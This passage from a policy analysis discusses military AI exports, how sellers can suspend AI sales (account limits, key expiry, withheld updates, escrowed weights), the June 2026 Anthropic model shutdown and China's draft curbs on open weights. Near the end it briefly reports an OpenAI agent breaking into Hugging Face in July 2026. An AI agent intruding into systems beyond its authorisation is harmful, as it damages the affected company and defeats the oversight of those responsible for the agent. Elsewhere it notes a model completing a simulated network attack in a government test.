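Several other countries sell military AI. Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment* reports that armed forces across Europe have tested Helsing's HX-2 drone. Helsing also offers an intelligence platform called Clarity. The French company Thales is discussing its HexaForce command software with several NATO members, and Sweden's Saab agreed in June 2026 to buy 10% of Comand AI, a French developer of battlefield software. Turkey exports the Kargu-2 drone, and Israel has sold drones that autonomously home in on radar signals since the 1990s.

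Some of Palantir's customers are planning to replace it. According to Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026), the Dutch army wants a European alternative by 2028, and France and Germany agreed in July to explore building their own defence software. Poland is developing two systems, AIRON and NEFRYT, that could eventually replace Palantir's tools.

Export controls on components have not stopped weapons makers from getting them. A Russian Geran-4 drone shot down in August 2026 contained nearly 100 foreign components, according to Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026). Seven of the 12 components with readable dates were from 2026, more than three years after Western governments restricted such exports to Russia.

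### Whether to supply allies

The military case for supplying allies is strong where they face a capable enemy. Better guidance reduces losses of drones and pilots, and a shared system lets officers from different countries work from the same information. The supplier may also gain some influence over how the system is used through training, updates and the terms of the contract.

That influence is hard to combine with the independence that buyers want. If Mosley is right that nobody outside can switch Maven off, neither Palantir nor Washington can stop a customer from using it for an unlawful attack. They can refuse the next update, which may matter a lot over five years but very little during a short war. A government that approves a sale because it expects to influence the buyer should therefore check how the contract would let it do so.

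The argument for restraint is that exported systems can spread beyond the buyer and out of the seller's control. Whoever captures a system has no reason to keep the limits the buyer accepted. Bondar says Russia has continued to develop and deploy its V2U drone despite the civilian casualties it has caused. An ally may also pass drones to a militia that the seller would never have approved.

Refusing to sell basic guidance models does little to slow their spread, since guidance modules are cheap and other countries make them. Sellers have more reason to hold back large collections of combat data and models trained on secret sensor readings, and to refuse buyers with a record of passing weapons on. Before selling a drone model, the seller can ask whether it would still approve the sale if the enemy had a readable copy within a few months. Headquarters software is easier to supply to an ally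 because it stays in a guarded building and the enemy would usually have to steal it.

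## Suspending a sale, and what buyers ask for in return

A seller that finds a breach can warn the buyer, limit its use of the system, withhold updates, revoke a key, close accounts or stop supplying chips. Most of these steps work only while the buyer still needs something from the seller. Buyers worry that a seller, or its government, could take the same steps against a buyer that has kept its promises. Many had new reason to worry in June 2026, when an American government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer.

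### Which steps work for which arrangement

A warning is possible under any arrangement, but how seriously the buyer takes it depends on what the seller could do next.

| Arrangement | Works at once | Works slowly | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access from the seller's country | Limiting volume; closing accounts | Withholding new versions | Stopping chip supplies, because the buyer needs no chips |
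| Local hosting | The same, while the seller controls the machines | Withholding new versions; stopping chip supplies | Closing accounts, if the host state has taken over the machines |
| Sealed hardware with a connection | Limiting volume; revoking the key | Withholding updates and spare parts | Any step against a readable copy that someone has extracted |
| Sealed hardware without a connection | Nothing | Letting the key expire; withholding updates and spare parts | Remote commands, and any step against an extracted copy |
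| Licensed weights | Nothing | Withholding updates and support; stopping chip supplies | Limiting volume; revoking keys; closing accounts |
| Open weights | Nothing | Keeping later versions closed; stopping chip supplies | Everything else |

A seller that hosts the model can match its response to the seriousness of the breach. If a ministry has lent its login to another agency, a warning and a new password may be enough. If the ministry does it again, the seller could cut its limit from 20,000 requests a day to 2,000, leaving enough for urgent medical summaries while officials investigate. Using the model for weapons work or large-scale distillation justifies closing the account.

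An air-gapped machine runs until its key expires. Suppose an inspector visits every 90 days, and the seller sends a new 90-day key at some unrelated time between visits. On average, a breach goes unnoticed for 45 days and the key then has another 45 days left, so the buyer gets about 90 days of forbidden use and could get nearly 180. If the inspector brings the new key and installs it only after checking the log, the old key expires on the day of the visit. The average then falls to 45 days, and a buyer that refuses the visit gets no new key.

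A seller that withholds updates should usually still send security fixes, because an unpatched server is easier to break into and thieves may want the seller's weights.

Once a buyer has readable weights, the seller can't immediately stop it from running the model. Withholding newer versions hurts the buyer only until open models overtake those versions. Cutting off chip supplies takes even longer to have an effect. If, for illustration, 5% of a buyer's chips fail each year and it can't replace them, it still has 86% of them after three years (0.95^3). A chip embargo does more to limit a buyer's growth than to stop its current work.

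Governments can keep the option of suspending a sale by granting permission that they can later revoke. EnterpriseAM reports that Washington approved the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Saudi Arabia depends on a licence that the US can revoke for a particular product or user. The UAE instead has a standing status in the regulations, part of which lapses in April 2027. Revoking the Saudi licence would stop later shipments, but chips already in Riyadh would keep working.

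### How buyers responded to the June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on Friday 12 June. By Sunday the European Commission was assessing the effect on European users. Its spokesperson for technological sovereignty, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

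On Monday Henna Virkkunen, a Commission executive vice-president, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) adds that she urged the EU to adopt measures quickly to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. She did not announce that the Commission would stop using American models. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) describes one such measure, a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act published earlier in June, which aims to prevent foreign states from deciding whether the EU has access to strategically important AI. The shutdown gave the act's supporters an example of that risk.

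Rival suppliers moved faster. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, list several launches that they consider responses to the order:

- Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and advertised access without borders.
- A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen.
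- The Japanese developer Sakana offered its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

Nobody can train a large model in a day, so Z.AI and Rio must have had theirs nearly ready. The order may have affected when they released them, and it gave suppliers a new way to advertise. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, published a post urging customers to use open weights to "control their fate". Graylin and Rosenwasser say the loss of trust will be hard to repair, but they don't name a customer that cancelled a contract.

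Customers had substitutes besides Anthropic's other models. According to the Foreign Policy In Focus article, the order did not affect OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in a British government test had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. A customer that needed Fable 5's capabilities could move much of its work to another American company, so some of the business Anthropic lost probably stayed in the United States.

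European researchers disagreed about what to do next. The Decoder quotes Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models because American ones could be "shut off at any time". Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Mythos or Fable. He wanted it to secure access through contracts linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade.

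### Open weights can stop coming too

A foreign government cannot take back a model that a buyer has already downloaded, but the buyer may not get the next version. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), by Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, described China's draft export controls as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models.

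Beijing had considered going further. In early July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

The October draft is milder. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government would offer automatic licences for exports involving open-source AI. Deploying a covered model on a foreign customer's machines would still count as exporting it. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* warns that exports under automatic licensing would still need a licence, and that Beijing could later narrow or withdraw the automatic option.

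According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the restrictions would not cover hosted Chinese models. The Indian Express concludes that foreigners could freely use a service that keeps them dependent on a Chinese provider, but would need Beijing's permission to receive the weights that could end that dependence.

The risk grows with the size of new models. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, well above the draft's limit of 2 trillion. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the outflow, though it isn't doing so.

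American developers don't offer a dependable replacement. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes their open releases as voluntary one-offs that nobody can plan around. It proposes giving the leading developers legal protection to cooperate on security in return for publishing capable models on a predictable schedule.

A ministry that relies on open weights should therefore keep its own copies of the weights, the licence and the software needed to run the model. An old version may keep summarising patient records well for years, but it would be much less useful against new kinds of cyberattack, and the ministry might then need a seller.

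### The argument that strict terms drive buyers away

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that, under the January 2025 rule on chips and models, countries outside the closest circle of US allies would slowly drift away from American control. It said they might turn to open models because the rule exempted published weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser similarly argue that suddenly cutting off access to hosted models shows other governments and businesses that depending on American AI is a risk.

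The full argument runs as follows:

1. Strict terms make buyers choose a rival or build their own system.
2. The seller then loses both the buyer's payments and its oversight of how the buyer uses AI.
3. Sellers and their governments should therefore keep terms loose.

If a suspended sale led buyers to switch to Chinese open models, they would lose little quality on much ordinary work. AKE's *China* (2026) reports that independent evaluators placed Kimi K3 third among model families in July, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which defends open models, puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price, though a single figure can hide large differences on hard tasks. ORF Middle East (2026) considers Chinese open models sufficient for most business work.

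The four-month lag that Epoch AI measured matters more to a bank defending its network than to a ministry summarising records. Buyers who need only ordinary abilities can therefore switch most easily, and a seller has little reason to impose strict terms on those abilities anyway. Buyers of a model with rare and dangerous abilities have fewer alternatives.

Price also explains much of the movement to Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. In August, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Those customers were in the United States, so export terms can hardly have driven them away from American models.

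The timing also supports this. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open models had less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Their article appeared on 1 July, so most of that growth probably came before the shutdown. OpenRouter's customers may also switch more readily than others, because the service is designed for comparing models. However, Uren notes that OpenRouter's figures miss anyone running open weights on private machines.

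A company that only sends requests over a network may be able to switch to another AI system by changing a few lines of software and repeating its tests. An army that has trained its staff on a system and connected it to secret data could need years to switch. Building a rival model is harder still. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told the Science Media Center that Mistral had "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough electricity.

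Lawfare gives an older example from telecoms, in which Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain its position in a network it could no longer do without. Such difficulties keep existing customers from leaving, so a seller that suspends a sale harshly is likely to lose future customers first. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would probably prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin".

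Rival sellers' terms also matter. No American contract can give a buyer as much freedom as GLM-5.2's licence. But if Beijing adopts its draft, a buyer that wants a later Chinese model may have to accept Chinese conditions instead of American ones.

A seller loses income when a buyer leaves, but it loses oversight only if the contract gave it some. A seller of readable weights had little oversight to begin with, and Palantir reportedly has no remote access to Poland's Maven system.

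Suppose a seller has 100 possible customers. All of them would accept loose terms without monitoring, but 20 would leave if the seller insisted on monitoring. It could then oversee the remaining 80, whereas under loose terms it would keep all 100 and oversee none. The 20 who leave may well include the buyers with the most to hide, along with some whose work is legitimately secret, so the seller can't treat the other 80 as representative of the market.

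Terms can be strict and still predictable, so the need for predictability doesn't mean they should be loose. Regnier objected to discrimination against partners. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy was struck that one foreign order could shut down a model overnight. Neither was objecting to a ban on weapons work or on passing the system to others.

*Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) calls for the United States to recalibrate its export controls and support open models, which is more modest than loosening every control. The argument is a good one against conditions that achieve little and against cut-offs without warning, but it is a weak reason to drop limits on a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

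### Contract terms that could suit both sides

Solicitors Journal advises lawyers to review several clauses after the shutdown, including those on suspension, export controls and force majeure. A force majeure clause excuses a party that cannot perform because of events beyond its control. Sellers will want the clause to cover government orders. A buyer could accept that in return for a refund, access to another model, and a promise that the seller will suspend only what the order requires.

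Buyers may ask for a notice period before a sale is suspended. Developers already give notice in ordinary business. Anthropic, for example, has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. The November 2026 rule on remote access gave existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence. The June order allowed no such period, and a contract can't force a government to allow one.

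A notice period also gives a dishonest buyer time to take what it can. At its average rate, Alibaba could have collected nearly 100 million more exchanges with Claude in 60 days. A contract could require the seller to give full notice for commercial disputes and policy changes, but let it cap volume immediately when it suspects distillation and close an account when someone has stolen the key.

Some grounds for suspension are already published. Israel's revised end-use promise of 2021 specified which uses could lead to spyware buyers losing the system, and Anthropic publishes its rule on foreign ownership. Published grounds for government orders are still only a proposal. BIS has not published criteria for the kind of letter it sent to Anthropic, although Mayer Brown has suggested how it could.

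A seller can at least promise to resist an order to suspend service. In April 2025, Microsoft said it would contest in court any government order to stop its cloud services in Europe. A court challenge may delay or narrow the order, but the service could still be down while the judges decide.

**Appeal to a neutral body.** Microsoft's agreement with G42 provides for arbitration in London. The known purpose is to let Microsoft collect penalties, and it is unclear whether G42 could use arbitration to challenge a cut-off.

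In 1987, arbitrators let the Japanese company Fujitsu study certain IBM programs inside a secured facility, under safeguards meant to protect IBM's secrets. A similar panel has been proposed for AI sales. It could examine the logs and decide within days whether a buyer had broken the terms. It could order a refund but not overrule an export ban. Its members would also need clearance to see the evidence, and an intelligence service might refuse to grant it.

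**A fallback model on the buyer's soil.** Some organisations have arranged this for themselves. When an OpenAI agent broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the safety filters on closed models could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions, according to an Nvidia account cited in Daily Sabah's *Who controls intelligence?* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, so it has an interest in telling the story. Poland is developing two systems of its own while it buys Maven.

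A clause requiring the seller to supply a fallback for use during a suspension appears to be only a proposal. The seller could install an older model in sealed hardware, with a key that lasts a year, and keep the newest model in its own data centre. The buyer should send a small share of its real work to the fallback every week. Otherwise, it may discover on the day of a suspension that the fallback no longer works with its records.

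**Weights in escrow.** Customers have long used escrow for ordinary software. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. In April 2025, Microsoft went further and promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if necessary. That promise covered cloud software, and there appears to be no public agreement that holds a leading model's weights in the same way.

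Depositing readable weights in escrow would create another copy to steal. It would be safer to keep the encrypted weights on a sealed server in the buyer's country and put only the key in escrow. The parties could split the key into three shares, one each for the seller, the buyer and the escrow agent, so that any two shares are enough to rebuild it. If the seller goes bankrupt, the buyer and the agent can restart the model without the seller's share. They should send their shares only to the sealed server, after it has passed remote attestation, so that the buyer never holds the whole key.

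Estonia's arrangement with Luxembourg shows that two governments can agree in advance on who controls data held abroad. Escrow of an American model is harder, because the seller's government would have to let the system run after ordering the seller to stop. An escrow agent who released a key while an order like the June letter was in force might break American law. The export licence would have to authorise the release from the start, and a government that agreed to this would give up much of its power to cut the buyer off.
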